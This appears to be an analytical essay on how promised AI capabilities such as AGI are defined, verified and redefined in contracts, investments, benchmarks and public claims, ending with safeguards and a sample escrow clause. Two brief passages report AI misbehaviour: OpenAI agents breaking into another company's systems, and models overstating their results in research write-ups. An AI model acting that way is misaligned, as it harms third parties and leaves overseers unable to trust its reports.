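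The April terms also removed what remained of the clause's original purpose. In 2019, OpenAI meant to keep AGI outside its commercial licence. By 2026, Microsoft had a licence to whatever models OpenAI produced through 2032, however capable they became. The licence is no longer exclusive, so AGI would not necessarily belong to a single company. Fixed dates removed the companies' reason to argue about the definition of AGI, but OpenAI's nonprofit has lost an automatic way to withhold AGI from the company's largest commercial partner.

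### Why the companies dropped the clause

Microsoft and OpenAI said they wanted to simplify their partnership and make it more predictable. That is believable, since nobody could have predicted how a panel would apply the 2019 definition. But the definition was just as vague when they kept it in October 2025 and confirmed it in February 2026, so something else must explain why they gave it up in April.

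OpenAI's need for other cloud companies fits the timing of the new terms well. Large businesses often want to buy AI from the cloud provider they already use, and Microsoft's exclusivity limited OpenAI's sales through other providers. Field connects the new terms to OpenAI's pursuit of these customers. OpenAI could in theory have ended the exclusivity by declaring AGI and convincing the panel, but negotiating with Microsoft was quicker and much more certain. The need for other cloud companies explains the end of exclusivity, but the companies could have ended it and still let the revenue payments depend on AGI.

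A planned stock market listing helps explain the limit on the payments. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for one, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Investors valuing a share can account for $38 billion of payments much more easily than for 20% of revenue until a group of unnamed experts agrees that OpenAI has built AGI. PitchBook argues that without the limit, OpenAI cannot cover its spending from its own income in time. If that is right, OpenAI needed a limit badly enough to give up its chance of ending the payments by building AGI.

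Microsoft's new stake in OpenAI, about 27%, probably made it easier for the two companies to agree. Ignoring tax, each dollar of revenue share that OpenAI pays Microsoft reduces the value of that stake by about 27 cents, so giving up the dollar costs Microsoft only about 73 cents. Microsoft also gains as a shareholder if OpenAI wins more customers on other companies' clouds.

The terms are weak evidence against the idea that the companies acted because AGI was close. If OpenAI had expected the panel to verify AGI within a year, it would have had little reason to promise payments through 2030, even with a limit. It probably expected AGI to take longer, expected the panel to be strict, or thought a fight with Microsoft would cost more than it saved. Microsoft may still have worried about an early declaration, since it accepted a limit on payments that might otherwise have continued for many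 years.

Musk's lawsuit is a less convincing explanation. The companies announced the new terms on the day the trial was due to start, and Microsoft was a defendant, accused of helping OpenAI betray its charitable mission. Ending an exclusive licence might have made the partnership look better to a jury. But Musk's complaint was about OpenAI's whole turn towards profit since 2019, which the amendment did nothing to reverse, and the need for customers and a listing would have been reason enough for both companies to sign it without a trial.

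## Amazon's OpenAI investment, the research intern goal and public claims of AGI

On 27 February 2026, the day Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that their definition of AGI had not changed, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Most of the money depended on a milestone that Amazon and OpenAI kept secret. OpenAI had also publicly set a goal of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026, but had not said what would count as one. Public claims about AGI are even less constrained, because each speaker can choose a definition.

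### The hidden milestone in Amazon's contract

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the American securities regulator, describes two purchases of OpenAI shares. Amazon would buy $15 billion of shares on 31 March 2026, and it committed to buy another $35 billion once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon could buy the second group of shares earlier, and its obligation to buy them would lapse at the end of 2028.

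Amazon filed the contract too, as Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026). The contract's name for the milestone is the "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon blacked out the definition, along with several conditions that could have blocked the payment. It gave the usual reason for such omissions, that the information was private and "not material". The second claim is surprising, because the milestone could force Amazon to pay $35 billion within days.

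Under the readable terms, OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of reaching the milestone, and Amazon then had five business days to pay. A late notice would only have postponed the payment, so Amazon's duty to pay depended on the milestone being reached, not on OpenAI choosing to announce it. The hidden definition might still have let someone at OpenAI decide whether the milestone had been reached. Microsoft's 2019 contract, by contrast, let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. Either Amazon or OpenAI could take a dispute to a Delaware court, and neither could change the terms without the other's written consent. The two companies may therefore have had precise criteria and good protection against drift, even though nobody else could see the criteria.

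The contract also fixed the share price at about $688, which reduced Amazon's incentive to deny that the milestone had been reached. If the milestone had raised the value of OpenAI's shares by 20%, Amazon would have received $42 billion of shares for its $35 billion. Amazon would have had a financial reason to dispute the milestone mainly if the shares' value had fallen below the agreed price.

### Whether the milestone was AGI

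Shortly before the companies signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI's reaching AGI or going public. It cited three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI executives. Going public did become one of the triggers, which gives the report some credibility. But the negotiators could still have dropped or replaced the AGI trigger before the final draft, and the published contract doesn't show whether they did.

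Altman seemed to deny the AGI report in a television interview on the day of the announcement. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he said, according to GeekWire, which took this as a sign that the deal had no AGI clause. But The Information had described a deal in which Amazon's payment would start at AGI, not one that would stop there. Altman's statement could therefore be true whether or not Amazon's payment depended on AGI.

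The timing the companies expected is a better reason for doubt. OpenAI (2026) announced that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". A company could reasonably expect to meet a sales target or get a regulator's approval within months, but promising investors AGI on that schedule would be bold.

### How Amazon paid without a known trigger

Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI by 31 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon's filing that day listed payments of $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid the remaining $35 billion.

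The size of the second instalment, $13.7 billion out of $35 billion, suggests that Amazon bought voluntarily. The contract required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once if the Mandatory Funding Event occurred, but allowed it to buy "all or any portion" of them voluntarily. However, the contract also allowed a partial purchase if the law temporarily prevented a full one, so the amount alone doesn't settle whether the purchase was voluntary.

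Neither trigger had been met, according to a Financial Times report cited by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. People familiar with the deal told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their own contract in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over OpenAI's partnership with Amazon. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June, but the contract required payment only after a public filing, and Altman still had no timetable for a listing in late September, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*.

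Amazon therefore appears to have bought the shares early by choice, so the payment is not evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI or any other technical milestone. Amazon had commercial reasons to pay. OpenAI had agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years and to use large numbers of its Trainium chips, and a well-funded customer is more likely to keep those commitments. Amazon and OpenAI never had to agree in public on whether OpenAI had reached the hidden milestone, and outsiders still do not know what it was.

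### The goal of an AI research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, joined him and said the proposed system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information took Pachocki to be predicting AI that could do research at an intern's level.

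The research intern goal specified a job title and a deadline, but the press reports mention no list of tasks, success rate or outside judge. Interns' work also varies widely. One intern may spend the summer fixing someone else's code, while another, halfway through a doctorate, may design an experiment and publish the results.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached its research intern goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At the company's developer conference three weeks later, Altman said, without mentioning measurements, "We now have an AI research intern."

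The definition is a fair reading of "intern". Interns usually work under direction on problems that somebody else has chosen, and a few days of a skilled researcher's work is a serious assignment for one. But OpenAI published the definition together with the verdict, when it already knew how its systems performed. It had set no earlier criteria, so this was not quite definitional drift. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the grade.

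### What OpenAI measured

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its staff use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents did 3.1 working days of labour for every working day of human labour. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although OpenAI noted that its supply of computing power had also grown. Such heavy use suggests that the agents are useful, but it does not show that they work at the level of an intern.

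OpenAI came closer to testing the claim when it used another AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which may have raised or lowered the reported success rates.

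Constantin reports a simpler figure from Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, who said at the developer conference that the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. OpenAI never said what share of tasks a system must complete to meet the goal. A system that completes 35% of such tasks alone would pass if the threshold were a third but fail if it were half. The same system would score higher if a supervisor could step in, as OpenAI's definition seems to allow. The definition also covers tasks lasting a few days, while both figures are for tasks of about a day or less.

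Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had offered a different test in July, when he told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human intern for most tasks. This was only one employee's opinion, but a manager's preference is close to what people ordinarily mean by "intern-level". OpenAI could have tested this properly by giving the same assignments to interns and models and having researchers grade the results without knowing which were which.

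OpenAI had reasons to want a success by its own deadline, including its planned share listing, but its announcement was not straightforward promotion. In it, the company called its measurements preliminary, said that people still set its research priorities, and argued that the law should require AI companies to publish their progress towards automated research. It also described pausing some training after its agents broke into another company's systems.

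### How the claim compares with outside tests

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), published in October by the independent research group Epoch AI, gave models a harder task. They had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which is made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had not been exposed to that method. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had cut training costs by 20%, for example, 15% of that gain would be a 3% cut. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method.

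This result does not refute OpenAI's claim, because inventing a competitive training method is a task for an experienced researcher, and few interns would manage it. GPT-5.6 could be better than an intern at assignments with a clear goal, as Brown thought, and still be poor at deciding which idea to pursue. The study is more relevant to the "legitimate AI researcher" promised for March 2028.

However, Epoch AI also found that the two models that had not seen the method overstated their results in their write-ups. This matters for an intern because a supervisor who cannot trust an assistant's report has to check the work, which uses up some of the time the assistant saved. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar gap between doing the work and reaching a sound conclusion. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions,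 but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

In February 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI in a California court, arguing that its GPT-4 model, released a year earlier, was already AGI. His complaint defined AGI broadly, as a machine with human-like intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. It also relied on *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Microsoft researchers called GPT-4 an early but incomplete version of AGI. Musk asked the court to rule that GPT-4 therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence, which covered only pre-AGI technology.

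Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI was weak under the definition in the Microsoft contract, because GPT-4 could not outperform people at most economically valuable work. He withdrew the case that June. The Information observed that AGI was in the background throughout the trial of his later federal lawsuit but was not discussed directly, so nobody ruled on whether GPT-4 qualified.

Six weeks after filing the first lawsuit, Musk said in an interview that AGI would probably arrive the next year or within two years, if it meant AI smarter than the smartest human. This definition was stricter than the lawsuit's, so the two statements were consistent. But changing the definition moved AGI's arrival from the past to the future without any change in the technology.

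Both statements also served Musk's interests. A ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have hurt OpenAI, a competitor of his company xAI, and a stricter definition left xAI a chance of reaching AGI first. He may still have believed both statements. He had made similarly early forecasts about self-driving cars for years, so optimism could explain the second one.

### Altman's remark and its qualification

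Altman told Forbes in February 2026 that OpenAI had basically built AGI, or come very close to it. A few days later he said he had meant this as a "spiritual" statement, not a literal one, and that AGI still needed a number of medium-sized breakthroughs. He didn't define AGI in a way that would let a reader check either claim.

OpenAI had money at stake at the time, because its revenue payments to Microsoft would end once the expert panel verified AGI. But Altman withdrew the literal claim within days, which would be odd if he was preparing to declare AGI. A remark to a magazine had no force under the contract, and OpenAI is not known to have asked the panel for a verdict. The episode looks more like a casual exaggeration than a step in a negotiation, although the original remark probably reached more readers than the correction.

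### Two definitions from the founders of DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, but use different thresholds for AGI. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that he expected AGI within two to three years.

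Physicists could recognise a correct answer to Hassabis's test, so it is much easier to judge than "most economically valuable work". Running the test would be harder, because someone would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, and what remained might be too little to train a capable model. The test is also far above ordinary human ability, since almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed it.

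Legg's "Minimal AGI" need only do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He distinguishes it from full AGI, which would also match the achievements of exceptional scientists and artists. In November 2026 he gave Minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

| Speaker | What AGI has to do | When it arrives |
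|---|---|---|
| Musk, February 2024 | Show human-like intelligence across many tasks | Already, with GPT-4 |
| Musk, April 2024 | Be smarter than the smartest human | 2025 or 2026 |
| Altman, February 2026 | Not stated | Already or nearly, then not literally |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Match the full range of human cognitive abilities | Between late 2028 and late 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | Before 2028, with a probability of 65% |

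Suppose that by late 2027 a system can do the everyday mental work of a typical adult but cannot produce original physics. Legg could then say that Minimal AGI had arrived on time, and Hassabis could say that AGI had not arrived, even though they agreed about everything the system could do.

Both men work for Google, so the company's interests cannot explain the difference between their forecasts. By 2011, about three years before Google bought DeepMind, Legg was already publishing forecasts of human-level AI centred on the late 2020s, so he did not choose his date to suit Google's recent spending on AI.

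## Which safeguards keep a promised capability from being redefined

Hassabis and Legg can use different definitions of AGI without harming anyone, because no customer has paid either of them for it in advance. When payment depends on a capability, the parties can protect its definition in several ways. Each prevents only some kinds of redefinition, so a careful contract would usually combine two or three.

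| Safeguard | What it prevents | How a party can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed at the sale, with a copy for the buyer | Changes to the wording, in either direction | Reading the same words differently |
| Independent judge | An interested party declaring success or failure | Influencing which version or setup the judge tests |
| Refund or escrow with a deadline | Keeping the money while delaying | Delivering a weak version just before the deadline |
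| Rules on names and "available now" claims | Selling a partial capability under the full name | Renaming the product and offering earlier buyers nothing |
| Subscription to present functions | Disputes over prepaid functions | Hinting at future functions in advertisements |
| Calendar date in place of a capability | Disputes over whether the capability has arrived | No need to, since the date comes whatever the technology does |

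### Criteria fixed at the sale

A buyer who keeps a copy of the original criteria can prove what the seller promised. Tesla owners who could not open their old agreements may struggle to do this. An emailed copy is usually enough. For stronger proof, the seller can publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short string of characters computed from its text. Changing even a comma produces a different string, so anyone can check whether a copy matches the agreed version.

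Web pages are a poor substitute because companies can easily edit them. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it published a page of test scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Emily Forlini, a Fortune journalist, compared archived snapshots of the page and found that OpenAI had changed five of the figures. The model's rate of hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some of the changes helped competitors, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. But without the snapshots, a customer who bought the model because of the 2% figure could not have proved that the page had shown it.

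A fixed text prevents anyone from loosening or tightening the wording later, but it can't make vague words precise. The Seoul court had the original terms and still had to choose between a broad and a narrow reading of "self-driving". Precise wording has a different weakness, which cost the former shareholders of a robotics company about $300 million.

### The earn-out for Auris Health's surgical robots

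Johnson & Johnson bought the surgical robot maker Auris Health in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion upfront and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten regulatory and sales milestones, according to the law firm Sidley (2026). About 41% of the maximum price therefore depended on those milestones. An earn-out like this lets companies agree on a sale when they disagree about how well an unfinished product will turn out.

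Auris had two main products. Monarch guided a thin scope through a patient's airways to find and eventually treat lung cancer. iPlatform, a six-armed robot for the operating room, was still in development. Every regulatory milestone required the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to grant 510(k) clearance for a named device and surgical use. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) explains that a manufacturer gets this clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Monarch and the leading surgical robot, da Vinci, had both reached the market that way.

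J&J's robots met none of the milestones, although the milestones were excellent acceptance criteria by the AI industry's standards. Neither company decided whether a milestone had been met, and anyone could look up the FDA's decision.

After the sale, the FDA ruled out the 510(k) route for iPlatform's first surgical use. It required a De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device and typically takes longer and needs more data. J&J had also held iPlatform back. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (2024) found that J&J made iPlatform compete against Verb, its own delayed robot project with an Alphabet subsidiary, and then combined the two.

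J&J controlled the work and would have to pay if it succeeded, so the contract required it to make "commercially reasonable efforts", defined as its usual practice for "priority medical device products" with similar commercial potential. J&J had a reason to want iPlatform to succeed, since it saw da Vinci as a threat to its sales of surgical instruments. But a buyer in that position may still prefer to succeed shortly after the milestone deadlines.

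Fortis Advisors, which represented Auris's former shareholders, sued. In September 2024 Vice Chancellor Lori Will awarded them more than $1 billion. She found that J&J had not given iPlatform the effort it owed and had acted intending to avoid the payments. J&J could no longer reach the first iPlatform milestone as written because the FDA had closed the 510(k) route. But Delaware law reads into every contract a duty of good faith that can fill gaps the parties could not have foreseen. Will held that this duty required J&J to seek De Novo clearance and treat it as equivalent to a 510(k).

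The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part in January 2026. The contract had repeatedly specified 510(k) clearance and put the risk of FDA "developments" on Auris's shareholders. The FDA had also been publicly signalling a policy change, so the parties could have foreseen the problem and provided for it. The decision removed about $300 million from the award, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*.

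The Supreme Court upheld the damages for the later iPlatform milestones. A robot that had passed a De Novo review could be the comparison for its own later 510(k) applications, so those milestones were still within reach. J&J therefore owed them priority effort. The court also upheld a finding of fraud over a separate $100 million payment that depended on Monarch. J&J's chief executive had presented this milestone as almost certain without disclosing a patient's death and an FDA investigation that threatened it. Unlike in most advance sales, the buyer in this case had the crucial information. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), one of the winning side's law firms.

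Both courts had a reasonable view of the first milestone. The shareholders presumably cared whether surgeons could legally use iPlatform, not which route the FDA used to authorize it, and De Novo clearance would have shown at least as much about the robot. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supporting J&J, argued that judges should not substitute one FDA route for another because the routes involve very different risks, costs and delays. That is true in general, although the courts accepted that the switch had no material effect on iPlatform's time and cost. The Supreme Court's rule lets companies rely on what they sign, but it puts the burden on whoever drafts the contract.

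Adding "or any other FDA authorisation to sell the device for that use" would have fixed the problem. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) reports the law firm Fried Frank's similar advice that drafters consider that a regulator may eliminate, replace or modify the approval they name. AI contracts are more vulnerable to this than medical ones because AI benchmarks go out of date much faster than FDA procedures. A payment tied to a benchmark needs a rule for what happens if the benchmark's owner retires it, leaks the answers or changes the scoring.

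### ARC-AGI-3 and the conditions of the test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games for testing AI, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. A player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), beating the benchmark means matching or exceeding human efficiency, on average, across all its private games when the AI sees them for the first time. Efficiency depends on the number of actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI needs a, its score for that level is

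(h / a)²,

up to a cap. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The harder levels count for more, and an AI gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish.

This is far more precise than "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Yet in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

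The two setups use different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, passes the model's moves back and controls what it remembers in between. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier model:

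| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reasoning setting | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Low reasoning setting | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| No reasoning | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapted harness, the model did better with its reasoning switched off than it did at full effort with the standard one.

OpenAI had argued for different test conditions in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI noted that its own products use both settings. It obviously gains from higher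 scores, but a test that discards a model's reasoning seems a poor guide to how the model will perform for customers.

ARC Prize first replied that it avoided provider-specific settings so that it could compare models fairly, according to The Decoder. Five weeks later it began publishing both scores, each labeled. This handled a disputed change openly, because readers could still see the result under the original conditions.

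Suppose a customer has agreed to pay a supplier $1 million once its model "solves ARC-AGI-3", and the supplier offers GPT-6.2. The supplier can cite ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists a single score of 100.00% for the model, and add that the customer will use the same memory features at work. The customer can reply that the foundation originally said its official scores would use no special harness, because a future AGI should not need "task-specific external handholding". On that basis the model scored 70.3%, so the supplier gets nothing.

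If the customer and supplier signed in the spring of 2026, the customer has the better argument, since the standard conditions were then the only official ones. If they signed after ARC Prize started to publish both scores, the supplier's reading is at least as good. But a determined lawyer could reject both readings, because the foundation defined success across all private games, and a commercial model's score normally covers only half of them. The foundation has two private sets of 55 games, and it uses one for commercial models and reserves the other mainly for its own competition.

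Even "solves" is ambiguous. An AI that finished every level with 19% more actions than the baseline would score about 70%, and so would one that matched people on seven out of ten games and failed the rest completely. Most people would say that only the first had solved the games.

A supplier can also raise a score by building better software, called a harness, around an unchanged model. Strands Agents, which makes such software, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, a model listed at 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. ARC Prize's early tests suggest that a customer who pays for such a score could be buying a solution to only one kind of puzzle. A harness that researchers had designed with some of the public games in mind raised an older Claude model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it.

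ARC Prize was more careful when its own money was at stake. It offered $700,000 to the first "eligible" agent to score 100% (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*). The best entry in 2026 scored 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the winning entries were all open source and could run offline. A commercial model had reached 100% a few weeks earlier, but the rules made it ineligible for the prize.

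### An independent judge

An outside judge prevents the parties with money at stake from deciding whether the capability has arrived. This guards against sellers declaring it too early and investors declaring it too late. The judge needs enough information to test the capability and must be able to start a review without waiting for an interested party to act. Microsoft and OpenAI's expert panel could not start on its own, because it had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI.

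ARC Prize illustrates what independence involves. Some of its donors are AI companies, so it has an interest in good relations with the firms it tests. Under its published testing policy, ARC Prize discloses its donors, gives them no say over its methods or the timing of results, and excludes staff from decisions about any company in which they have a personal interest. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result. When OpenAI advertised that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, ARC Prize praised the model but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, which is modest evidence that the arrangements work.

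An independent judge can still change the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026, within weeks of the launch, the human baseline changed from the second-best person on each level to the median person. Suppose the second-best person finished a level in 10 actions and the median person in 14. An AI that also took 14 would have scored 51% before the change and 100% after it.

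*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unusually lucky or efficient human run could set the old baseline, which gave ARC Prize a good reason to change it. No company had reached 1% at the time, so the change didn't save anyone from a bad result. But it made the benchmark easier, and a contract that referred only to "the ARC-AGI-3 score" would have become easier to meet. The parties can avoid this by naming the version, the scoring rules and the date.

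Judges can also depart from their own rules. ARC Prize's policy limits spending to $10,000 per test run, but the Astra runs it published cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. The extra spending probably gave a fuller picture of the model, but if a $1 million contract had depended on the result, the losing side would have objected to it.

### Refunds and escrow with a deadline

A deadline stops a seller from waiting indefinitely. A refund gives the seller a reason to meet it, and escrow makes the refund dependable because an independent agent holds the buyer's money until the judge certifies the capability or the deadline passes. Deferred revenue doesn't offer the same protection, because it is only an accounting entry and the company may already have spent the cash.

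The relabelling example from the first section shows what escrow changes. The buyer pays $8,000, full delivery costs $6,000, and relabelling costs $500 plus $1,000 in lost future sales. With the money in escrow, a seller that delivers earns $2,000. If q is the chance that the judge rejects the weaker version, a seller that relabels can expect to earn

(1 − q) × $8,000 − $1,500.

At even odds, relabelling earns the seller $2,500 under escrow, slightly more than delivery. With a strict judge and q at 0.9, the seller loses $700 by relabelling. Escrow therefore needs a good judge. Its main advantage over a lawsuit is that it covers every buyer automatically. When only one buyer in ten sued, relabelling cost the seller about $2,000 per buyer at even odds, compared with $5,500 under escrow.

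The evidence from the AI industry is indirect, because none of the companies whose promises went wrong had put customers' money in escrow. Apple announced the Siri delay within its own time limit, which suggests that even a rough deadline helps.

A deadline gives a seller that is nearly ready in the last month a strong reason to release whatever it has, which could be dangerous with a physical product such as a car. An extension that the buyer can accept or refuse, with the refund still available, reduces this pressure.

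### Rules on names and "available now"

California's Senate Bill 1398, in force since 2023, covers partly automated driving features that steer and control speed while a person supervises. Manufacturers and dealers may not name or market such a feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous, or that the feature can do something it can't. They must also give the buyer a separate notice describing the feature's functions and limits when they deliver a new car or add the feature by a software update. The law treats a misleading name as misleading advertising, for which the California DMV can suspend a company's licence.

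A rule against misleading product names works against relabelling when a product is sold, because the regulator has to decide only whether the name fits the product. In the DMV's case against Tesla, the administrative judge wrote that the company's naming followed a "long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, Electrek reported.

But a naming rule protects only future customers, and only where it applies. After Tesla dropped "Autopilot" in California, Carscoops noted that Tesla's cars still carried the name in other parts of the world. A regulator could protect earlier buyers by adding a condition to its order that the new name does not change any obligation under the old one.

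Federal law has no special rule for AI names, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unsupported claims about any product. In September 2024 it announced a settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify past subscribers. The FTC requires companies to have evidence before they make a claim, which is useful because contract disputes usually begin years afterward. This requirement is harder to apply to forecasts because a company cannot test a product that does not exist yet.

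"Available now" claims need a different rule, because a collective name such as Apple Intelligence can include features that haven't been released. A regulator could allow the phrase only beside an individual feature that customers can use that day, and require companies to list the rest separately. An honest company would only have to add a few lines of text. Settlements as small as Apple's may do little to deter misleading claims.

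### Subscriptions and calendar dates

Subscriptions such as Tesla's avoid disputes over prepaid functions, but buyers can still pay for a future capability through another purchase. Someone may spend $45,000 on a car instead of $40,000 because they expect to subscribe to unsupervised driving in a few years. The extra $5,000 pays for that future capability, but no contract mentions it and no refund covers it. The seller has then pre-announced the capability instead of selling it in advance, which gives the buyer even less protection. Subscriptions work best for software that people can cancel without having bought expensive equipment first.

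Contracts can avoid disputes over whether a capability has arrived by using a date instead, as Microsoft and OpenAI did for their revenue payments in April 2026. This suits parties who mainly want to know how long an arrangement will last, but it works less well for buyers of future technology, who then pay whether or not the technology works.

A fixed price can reflect the risk that a promised capability does not arrive on time. Suppose an investor owes a start-up $100 million if its system passes a test by 2029, and both think it has a 40% chance. They could agree instead on an unconditional payment of $40 million on the same date. Neither would then have any reason to dispute the result. But a start-up that privately put its chances at 80% would give up half of what it expected to receive, and the investor would lose one way of rewarding success.

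### A sample clause

The clause below is for a fictional accounting program called Tallow. Customers pay $20,000 for it in advance, and it does not yet work well enough to use unsupervised.

Suppose a buyer puts down $20,000 for Tallow, a future AI system, under a contract that says it will prepare a small company's monthly accounts. Tallow passes if at least 190 of 200 sets of accounts match the version agreed by two certified accountants, to within 0.5% on every line. The test uses records the seller has not seen and the version of Tallow on sale to ordinary customers, with default settings and at most $40 of computing per set. Nobody may help Tallow or correct its work. An accountancy firm that does no other business with either party runs the test, and if it withdraws, the national accountancy institute appoints another. An escrow agent holds the $20,000 and pays the seller when Tallow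 passes. If Tallow has not passed by 31 December 2028, the agent returns the money with interest within ten days, without waiting for a request. Any change to the contract needs the buyer's signed consent, and a buyer who refuses keeps the existing terms. If new accounting rules make the test impossible, the firm running it chooses the nearest equivalent, and the buyer may take a refund instead.

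The clause doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the seller's easiest trick is to keep taking the test. Suppose Tallow gets 93% of accounts right, below the required 95%. It has about a 17% chance of passing a single test with 200 random sets by luck, but about a 66% chance of passing at least once in six attempts on fresh records.

Allowing only one attempt would be hard on an honest seller, though, because a version that gets 96% right deserves to pass but would fail about 18% of the time. Allowing two attempts would cut that to 3%, but it would also raise the 93% version's chance of passing to about 30%. A larger test distinguishes the two versions better. If Tallow had to get 950 sets right out of 1,000, the 93% version would have less than a 1% chance of passing on one attempt.

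Both sides could exploit other gaps:

| Gap | How a party could use it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Small company" | The seller suggests records from cafés with one bank account | Fix the mix of industries and sizes in advance |
| "Default settings" | The seller changes the defaults for the week of the test | The judge buys Tallow anonymously, as an ordinary customer |
| Payment on passing | The seller later substitutes a cheaper, weaker model | The agent keeps a fifth of the price until a second test a year later |
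| Ten permitted failures | Tallow fails on every company with a payroll | Require a minimum score for each type of company |
| "Signed consent" | The seller offers three free months for a click on new terms | Use a separate form that states the refund the buyer is giving up |
| "Impossible" | A buyer who has found a cheaper product uses a minor rule change to get out | Let the judge decide what counts as impossible |

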